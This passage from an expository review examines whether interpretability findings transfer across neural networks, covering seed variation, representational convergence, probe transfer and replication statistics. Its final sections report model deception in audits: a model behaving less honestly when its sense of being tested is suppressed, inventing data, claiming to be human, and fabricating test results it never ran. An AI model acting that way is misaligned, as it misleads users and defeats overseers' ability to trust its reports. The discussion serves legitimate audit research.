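Probes often still work after fine-tuning because the fine-tuned model keeps the original model's coordinates. Separately trained models don't share coordinates, and few of their neurons match, but they tend to agree on which inputs are broadly similar. For example, two networks might both represent cats as more like dogs than like lorries, even if they use different neurons. Separately trained models agree less on the exact distances between inputs, and two language models agree far more than a language model and an image model do. Researchers have also moved probes and steering directions between families of language models, with some loss.

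### Image networks that differ only in seed

Neuroscientists often compare brains using representational similarity analysis, which also works on neural networks. Researchers record a layer's activations for a set of images, make a table of the distances between the activations for each pair of images, and correlate this table with one from another network. Like CKA, this method doesn't require pairing neurons across networks.

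Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, used this method on ten image-recognition networks that differed only in their starting weights. The networks had the same design and saw the same training photographs in the same order. All ten learned to sort small photographs into ten categories, with accuracies between 84.4 and 85.9%. The team then showed each network 1,000 test photographs, which gave 499,500 distances per layer, and measured consistency as the squared correlation between two networks' tables of distances.

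Consistency was high in the first layer but fell to 44% in the last, a correlation of about 0.67. The drop was about as large as for networks trained on entirely separate photographs of the same categories. The size of the drop varied with the network and the measure. A second network design had a consistency of 71% in its last layer. AlexNet, a larger network, fell to 62% in one late layer but recovered to 84% in the next-to-last. When the team measured straight-line distance instead of correlation distance, consistency in the last layer of the original networks was 74%.

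The networks differed mostly in the distances between photographs within the same category. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each category and compared only the distances between the ten averages, consistency in the last layer was 88%. One network's distances between category averages, such as cats and dogs, would therefore describe the other networks well, but its distances between individual cat photographs would not.

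The networks became less alike as they trained. Consistency between their last layers was highest after the first pass through the training data, then fell and levelled off after about 50 of the 350 passes. Mehrer and colleagues suggest that the networks diverged because the task requires them to separate the categories but hardly constrains how they arrange photographs within each category.

They therefore tested whether dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, would supply the missing constraint. Switching off 60% of units raised consistency from 44% to 64.7%. Also using dropout during testing, and averaging ten samples, raised it to 67.8%. At 80% dropout, consistency started to fall because the networks agreed less on the category averages too. So some of the variation between seeds depends on the training method, as it did when weight decay made attention heads more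 stable.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks become more alike as they become more capable. They propose that networks trained on different data, even different kinds such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

They measured agreement by counting shared nearest neighbours:

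score = average over inputs i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) is the set of k inputs that network A represents as most similar to input i, and N_B(i) is the same for network B. If k is ten and the two networks share three nearest neighbours for every input, the score is 0.3. To compare an image model with a language model, the team used pictures with captions and checked whether the captions of a picture's nearest neighbours in the image model were also the nearest neighbours of its own caption in the language model.

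Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more like those of image models. But the highest similarity score between a language model and an image model was only 0.16, meaning they shared fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

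They expect convergence partly because each additional task rules out some representations, so a model that has to do many tasks has fewer options. A larger model is also more likely to find the best remaining option, and training tends to favour simple solutions. The first argument could explain why the networks Mehrer and colleagues trained diverged, since sorting photographs into ten categories is a single narrow task. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two teams also used different measures.

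Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. They consider networks that learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data, such a network represents the similarity of a and b as

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability of observing both close together. If each occurs 5% of the time and they occur together 1% of the time, the logarithm is log(0.01/0.0025) = log 4. These probabilities are the same for pictures and descriptions, so both kinds of network end up with the same similarities.

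Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge that missing information would limit how far models can converge. Agreement between models also doesn't prove that they have discovered the structure of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the measured agreement may come from spurious correlations.

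### Does the agreement depend on how researchers measure it?

Gröger and colleagues applied their shuffling method to 204 pairs of image and language models to correct for layer width and the number of layer pairs searched. The correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85, because the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, regardless of layer width.

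Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend in global similarity largely disappears, though a correlation of 0.45 is still moderate. They propose a narrower hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge on which inputs are close neighbours but not on the distances between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. Counting shared neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. It joins all the inputs in each network with the shortest possible set of links, then counts how many links two networks have in common. After the same correction for chance, agreement remained and generally rose with capability, so convergence isn't limited to close neighbours.

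Agreement weakened at both scales when they also required the distances to match. They gave each shared link or neighbour a weight of

exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

where D_A and D_B are the distances in the two networks after rescaling. With τ = 1, a pair that is twice as far apart in one network counts half. With their strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, even a 1% difference reduces the weight to practically zero. Few networks could pass such a test, so failing it is weak evidence that the distances differ by much.

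Sample size matters more when comparing images with text. Huh and colleagues looked for the ten nearest neighbours among only 1,024 pictures and captions. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that two models may pick the same neighbour from such a small set just because it contains nothing closer. In a larger set, an image model might find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the team increased the set to 15 million, the score for one image model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

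Pairs of the same kind kept much higher scores in the larger sets, from 0.35 to 0.62. The score between images and text also stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the set, at 1% of its size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They add that the "local" agreement Gröger and colleagues found was coarse, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%.

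Koepke and colleagues gave six language models long descriptions of photographs and compared how the models ranked the distances between descriptions in the same category. Models from different families agreed closely, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The small image networks that Mehrer and colleagues studied disagreed most on distances within a category, so that finding may not apply to large models trained on broad data.

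Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether more capable ones still agree more with image models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models did not continue the earlier trend. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) attributes part of this to poor captions. With the short, noisy Wikipedia captions used in the original study, agreement correlated at 0.46 with scores on a general knowledge test. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after a language model shortened the captions to a tenth of their length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with scores on a mathematics test. These experiments again used ten neighbours among 1,024 samples, so they support the trend only for broad agreement.

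### Translating embeddings without matching examples

If two models arrange texts in the same shape, we should be able to match their points without knowing any pairs to begin with. In the same way, two unlabelled maps of the same towns can be lined up, even if one is rotated, as long as the towns form an irregular enough pattern. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this kind of matching with text embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of whole passages.

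The vec2vec method trains a network to translate embeddings from one model into the space of another through a shared intermediate space. The two models embed different texts, so the training data contains no pairs of embeddings of the same text. The network learns to produce vectors that a second network can't distinguish from the target model's real embeddings. It also has to preserve the similarities between texts and recover the original vector when it translates an embedding into the other model's space and back.

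Jha and colleagues tested each translated embedding by finding its closest match among 8,192 real ones. For models built on different underlying networks, the closest match was correct 82 to 100% of the time, compared with about 0% without translation. Three of the models were built on BERT, an older language model, and their embeddings matched correctly at least 99% of the time without translation. These models probably kept many of BERT's coordinates, much as a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's.

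The translators worked less well on unfamiliar material. Jha and colleagues had trained them on search questions and passages from Wikipedia. On medical records, the success rate for translating between models with different underlying networks ranged from 1 to 60%. For translations to and from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, it ranged from 0 to 72%. Training was also unstable, so the team ran it several times and kept the best result.

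These results are strong evidence that text embedding models share much of their geometry. Vec2vec finds a translation between the models' embeddings and identifies individual texts, whereas a score for shared neighbours could be moderate even if no translation existed. But developers train embedding models specifically to place texts with similar meanings close together, so these models are more likely to have similar geometry than the middle layers of chatbots are.

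### From shared geometry to shared directions

Even perfect agreement on distances between inputs wouldn't show that two networks have the same heads. Suppose one head in network A adds a vector to the residual stream, while two heads in network B each add half of it. The residual streams are identical afterwards, and so are all the distances. But ablating one of these heads removes the whole vector in A and only half of it in B. Similarity between two models' layers therefore doesn't justify applying a claim about head 9 in layer 9 of one model to the other.

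A claim about a direction, such as the direction that separates true statements from false ones, has a better chance of holding in another network. If the two networks' layers are related by a rotation or another linear map, researchers can fit the map on ordinary text and use it to convert the direction from one layer to the other. Shared neighbours alone don't guarantee that such a map exists. For example, one network might arrange people's ages along a straight line and another around three quarters of a circle. Each age would have the same nearest neighbours in both, but in the second network the direction towards "older" would be different at every age.

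The first tests of this kind in language models mostly transferred directions between sizes of one model family. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes using small models to find steering vectors for larger ones. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that probes moved from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model, but sparse autoencoders needed further training. In *VERS* (2026), a steering direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reduced expressions of doubt in every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to 235 billion. A more complex tool, which describes activations in words and rebuilds them from the description, transferred only partly, recovering 63% of the variation in the small model's activations and 33 to 39% in two larger models.

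### Moving probes and steering vectors between families

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested whether directions transfer between three model families, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted linear maps between the models on neutral text, then used the maps to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment.

A probe and a steering vector can need different conversions when moved from one model to another, because a probe reads activations and a steering vector changes them. Suppose model A stores two properties as (a, b) and model B stores them as (a, 10b). A probe that computes a + b has weights (1, 1) in A but needs weights (1, 0.1) in B to give the same answer. A steering vector that raises both properties by 1 is (1, 1) in A and (1, 10) in B. If the models differed only by a rotation, the same conversion would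 work for the probe and the steering vector.

Sadeghi and Becker measured how far each moved probe's AUROC exceeded 0.5, the score for guessing, as a share of the same margin for the target model's own probe. For example, if the target's own probe scores 0.97 and the moved one 0.90, the moved probe keeps 0.40/0.47, or 85%. Across the 12 combinations of source model, target model and concept, moved probes kept 81 to 91%. Moved steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the steering vector kept a smaller share than the probe.

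The gap between probes and steering vectors is less certain than these figures suggest. Nine of the 12 results were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The target models' own probes were nearly perfect, which makes a moderate loss from moving a probe look small. Moved probes kept 65 to 79% on a scale that corrects for this, which was still more than the steering vectors kept in nine of the 12 cases. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which could explain some of the loss in steering.

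A probe that transfers well may still be a poor steering vector. Within each model, steering with the best truthfulness probe had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. Researchers therefore need to test a transferred direction for its intended use.

For each of 1,456 words, Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found the direction in a layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They compared how 23 language models from five families arrange these directions. In late layers, the average CKA between families, corrected for sample size, was 0.78, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. Much of this agreement was already present in the models' final output weights, which scored 0.64 by themselves.

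They also fitted a rotation between pairs of models on 6,000 words and used it to move the directions for 300 other words from one model to the other. The rotated directions had 92% of the steering effect of directions moved with the best unrestricted linear map. Both sets of directions were moved from another model, so the 92% doesn't measure how well the rotated directions worked compared with the target model's own.

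The rotations also worked between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, and rotated it into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about pictures. When they added it to the activations for a photograph of a dog, the model answered "elephant". Qwen3-VL was trained on images paired with text, which could explain the match, so they repeated the test with image classifiers trained without text. Directions from a language model raised the score of the intended class above almost all others, and directions from the classifiers could also steer the language model.

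## When is one model enough, and how many are needed otherwise?

One model is enough for a claim about that model. All its deployed copies have the same weights, so an accurate account of the heads and features in one copy describes the rest. An auditor who wants to know whether the model misleads its users doesn't need to retrain it from other seeds, because nobody will use the retrained versions. A claim about what most training runs produce needs models from at least five runs, and more if even one gives a different result.

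### What an audit of one model covers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products that share one set of weights but have different safeguards. Anything an auditor learns about the weights applies to both products, but it may not apply to everything a Fable user reads, because a less capable model can take over the conversation when a safety classifier blocks a request.

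The audit's findings may also have to hold for later versions of the same model. Anthropic ran most of its tests on the final version of the model, but its analysis of the model's internals used activations from an early snapshot. Studies of fine-tuning suggest that much of what researchers find in a snapshot survives further training, though a detector's threshold may not.

Even an audit of the final weights depends on evidence from other models. Suppose an auditor searches for a circuit that produces false statements and doesn't find one. This is reassuring only if the search would have found such a circuit if one existed, and researchers can best check that in models whose circuits they already know. For *MIB*, a set of standard tests for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do the IOI task with a known circuit, then scored search methods by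 how well they recovered it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends a similar check with Tracr, a tool that compiles transformers with known mechanisms. A method that fails such a test is unlikely to work in an ordinary model, and even one that passes might fail there because an ordinary model's mechanisms may be much messier.

Trott responds to two versions of the single-model objection, one of which is that interpretability is idiographic (concerned with individual cases), so generalisation doesn't matter. Trott replies that the field's aims are mostly nomothetic (concerned with general laws), and that interpretability would be much easier if lessons from one model applied to others. Sharkey and colleagues list goals of both kinds. Monitoring an AI system for signs of dangerous reasoning concerns one model at a time, while predicting when models will learn a particular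 ability requires knowledge of many.

The other version of the objection is that automated tools will soon map any new model quickly, so nobody will need to guess what is inside it. Trott answers that a theory of which models share mechanisms would still be scientific progress, and that researchers with maps of thousands of models would need a vocabulary for comparing them. These are good reasons to want a theory, but they don't show that an auditor needs one. A more practical reply is that automated searches often return different circuits when researchers repeat them. Someone therefore has to establish how far to trust a tool on a given kind of model, and any conclusion about that is a claim about many models.

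### How many training runs a general claim needs

Suppose researchers train a network n times from different seeds and find a certain circuit every time. If p is the share of all such training runs that would produce the circuit, the chance of finding it in all n is pⁿ. The smallest p for which this chance is at least 5% is

p = 0.05^(1/n)

If all five runs produce the circuit, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its frequency is 0.55. If the frequency were lower, the chance of finding the circuit in all five runs would be less than 5%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

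Psarou, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2025), in *Would you agree if N is three?*, apply the same reasoning to experiments on monkeys, which traditionally use two or three animals. They also allow for tests that detect an effect by mistake. If a search would find the circuit in 5% of the networks that lack it, a bound of b falls to (b − 0.05)/0.95. The last two columns of this table include that correction:

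| Runs | All have the circuit | All have it, corrected | One lacks it, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Psarou and colleagues consider a lower bound below 50% of little use, because it doesn't show that most of the population has the effect. Five runs are just enough to put the bound above 50% if all of them show the effect. If one run doesn't, researchers need eight in total. An uncorrected bound of 99% would take 299 runs, all showing the effect.

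A rival proposal was to test three animals and accept whatever at least two of them show. Psarou and colleagues calculate that if 20% of animals are unusual in the same way, this rule gives the wrong answer 10.4% of the time. They recommend either using one animal and limiting the claim to that animal, or using at least five. Their argument against using a second animal is partly ethical, and that part doesn't apply to training runs. A second run can also be enough to show that a circuit found in the first isn't present in every run.

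Researchers first have to rule out that the search missed the circuit. If five networks all have a circuit and a search has a 90% chance of finding it in each, the search will find it in all five only 59% of the time. The calculation of the bound assumes that the search never misses a circuit, so any misses make the bound too low.

The bound depends on what researchers count. All nine Pythia-14M seeds that Trott examined developed a head that attends to the previous token, so the bound is 0.72, or 0.70 after correction. If the claim were that this head is in layer 3, and five of the nine seeds had it there, the corrected bound would be 0.21.

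The calculation also covers only runs like those in the sample. With nine Pythia seeds, it applies to further Pythia runs of the same size on the same text, but not to Llama. Fifty seeds trained on one dataset can't show whether a circuit depends on that dataset, because if some peculiarity of the text produces the circuit, all fifty will have it. Pooling Trott's four model sizes gives 36 runs and an uncorrected bound of 0.92, but this treats the 36 as random draws from a single population. Trott points out that even the full set of existing models isn't a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and researchers build models that suit their purposes.

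### A protocol based on precision mapping

In precision mapping, neuroscientists map each person's brain separately before they compare people or compute an average. *Replications in Comparative Cognition* describes a similar approach in psychology, where researchers run many trials on a few individuals, treat each individual as a complete experiment and use further individuals as replications. Researchers could likewise study each neural network separately before they compare networks or average across them.

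Consider three networks, A, B and C, that differ only in seed. Researchers randomly split the prompts for a task into two halves and run the whole circuit search on each half, which gives two maps per network. They then measure the overlap between each first-half map and each second-half map. These scores are invented:

| | A, second half | B, second half | C, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first half | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
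| B, first half | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| C, first half | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The diagonal shows how well each network's map repeats, and the other six scores, which average 0.50, show how similar the networks are to each other. The maps of A and B are repeatable but overlap by only about 0.50, so the difference between the two networks is probably real. The two maps of C agree no better than maps of different networks do. Researchers can't tell whether C is unusual until they map it more reliably, for example with more prompts.

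To judge how large the difference between A and B is, they also need the score of unrelated networks. If untrained networks score 0.20, A and B have about half of the similarity that the measurements could have detected:

(0.50 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.5

Researchers have to match the heads of different networks before they can compute an overlap, and matching raises the score by selecting favourable pairs. For a fair comparison, they should use the same procedure to match heads between two maps of the same network, even though they already know which heads correspond.

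Splitting the prompts reveals only one source of error. Méloux and colleagues also varied the amount of random noise they added to the vectors that represent the tokens, which is how they corrupted the prompts. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2. Two teams that chose different noise levels could therefore find different circuits in the same network, even if each team's own results were consistent.

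Control experiments can also need repeating. A common control is to ablate randomly chosen heads and check that this has less effect than ablating the circuit. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated this control with eight more random selections in models with about a billion parameters. In OLMo 1B, the results stayed within about one percentage point, so a single selection would have been enough. In Pythia 1B, the control had a large effect that depended mainly on which heads were selected. The paper recommends at least five selections when a control has a large or unexpected effect.

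After mapping each network, researchers can look for patterns that the maps share. They might notice that in networks A and B, a head that detects a repeated name sends its output to a head that suppresses it. With a better map of C, they might find the same arrangement there. Since they found the pattern by searching these three networks, they should test it on new ones. If five new networks all have it, the bound of 0.55 is calculated from those five alone.

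Averaging makes sense only then, and researchers should average the findings. If the suppressing head is 70%, 75% and 80% of the way through the three networks, its average depth is 75%. This average describes a head that exists in every network, unlike an average taken by head number.

### How far evidence from small models reaches

Training a model five times costs about five times as much as training it once, and few groups can afford to train a large language model even once. Most developers also don't release checkpoints or additional seeds. The comparisons of neurons and heads across seeds described earlier therefore stop at 410 million parameters. Trott recommends using models whose developers do release them, such as Pythia and OLMo 2, and notes that not every study needs both checkpoints and additional seeds. For example, a study of where heads form needs several seeds but no checkpoints.

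Researchers can't use a small model to study abilities it lacks. Mueller and colleagues report that GPT-2 small completed 92% of IOI prompts correctly but scored 9% or less on arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science. Llama-3.1 8B scored 95% on addition and 69% on IOI, where the test required it to generate the right name. They also warn that GPT-2 small may use qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models, even on tasks both can do.

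Researchers can't simply extend trends found in small models to large ones, because studies have found different trends. Trott found that the development of previous-token heads was more similar between larger models than between smaller ones. Bali and colleagues found that attention heads in the middle layers were less stable in deeper models. Méloux and colleagues found that circuit searches gave less consistent results in Llama-3.2 1B than in GPT-2 small, but that result depends on the search method as well as the model.

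The mechanisms most likely to generalise are those that would be useful in any language model. Trott suggests looking for functions that researchers can define in terms of tokens, without assuming human concepts, and that clearly help to predict the next token. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, meet both conditions. If they appear in small models of many sizes, it would be reasonable to expect them in a large one. Assuming the same about a deception circuit found in a single small model would be much riskier.

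If five small networks solve the same task with different circuits, large networks won't necessarily differ too, but a researcher who has studied only one large network can no longer assume that its circuit is typical.

Some sources of variation in large models take less compute to test than others. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder several times on one model, or fine-tune the same base model with several random seeds. A developer could also train several small versions of a new design before training the large one. None of these tests shows how much the large model would differ if it were trained again from scratch.

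### What researchers recommend reporting

*Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes that researchers apply an interpretability method K times with different seeds and report the average agreement between every pair of results:

stability = (1/(K(K − 1))) Σ Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ)

Here Fᵢ is the set of features or circuits found with seed i, Align measures the similarity between two sets, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different seeds. If three results agree pairwise at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the stability is 0.7. Only the method's seed varies, so a high score shows that the method gives repeatable results on one model, and results could still differ on a retrained model. Researchers who also retrain the model should report stability across method seeds and stability across retrained models separately. The review also recommends testing whether small adjustments to the settings change the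 results, and whether interventions have the same effect on paraphrased prompts.

Méloux and colleagues want papers on circuits to report how much the circuits overlap and how much their error varies when researchers resample the prompts. They also ask researchers to justify their settings and to disclose when a mechanism appears under only one set. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* calls for records of seeds, checkpoints, thresholds and code complete enough for an auditor to recompute the statistics. It also recommends negative controls, such as scrambling a model's weights to confirm that a result depends on what the model learned.

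*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes MechEvalAgent, an automated system for checking interpretability studies. It assesses whether a study's conclusions match its results, whether the results are reproducible and whether they generalise to another model or dataset. To test reproducibility, a language model repeats the study in a new session from the plan and the code, without access to the original report, because it might copy the conclusions. Reproducing a study shows that its results follow from its procedure, but the finding could still be peculiar to one network, so generalisation has to be tested separately.

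### Repeating a test on successive models

Developers rarely publish copies of a large model trained from different random seeds, but they do release new versions and can repeat the same interpretability test on each. Anthropic began using mechanistic interpretability tools in its pre-release evaluations with the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, and in 2026 it repeated one experiment on several models. The experiment suppresses a model's internal representation of being tested and measures whether the model then behaves worse.

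*Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), a commentary that quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, states that Anthropic used the same three steering vectors as for Claude Mythos Preview, announced nine days earlier. Anthropic presumably recomputed the vectors from the same examples, since a vector from one model may not have the same meaning in another. Suppressing the representation increased deception and important omissions slightly more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. In some conversations, the model invented data or claimed to be human. Anthropic called the effect modest overall but moderately concerning, because it suggests that some of the model's honesty may depend on being in situations that resemble a test.

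Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports the experiment again and describes the behavioural effects of evaluation awareness as modest. Successive Claude models are not independent samples, so the series can't establish how common the effect is among language models. It is better suited to showing whether a new version differs from the last. To judge that, a developer also needs to know how much the result varies across repeated tests of one version, because a slightly larger effect could be noise.

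In September, Anthropic analysed the internals of Claude Mythos 5.1 with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns an activation into a written description. It had also used this tool on Claude Opus 5. In one case, the model told a user that a new game strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs. It had not run any tests, and the descriptions indicated that it was inventing the result. Anthropic judged the problems it found to be consistent with those in earlier models. It had mostly selected conversations that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the analysis shows that similar kinds of problem recur but not whether their frequency has changed.
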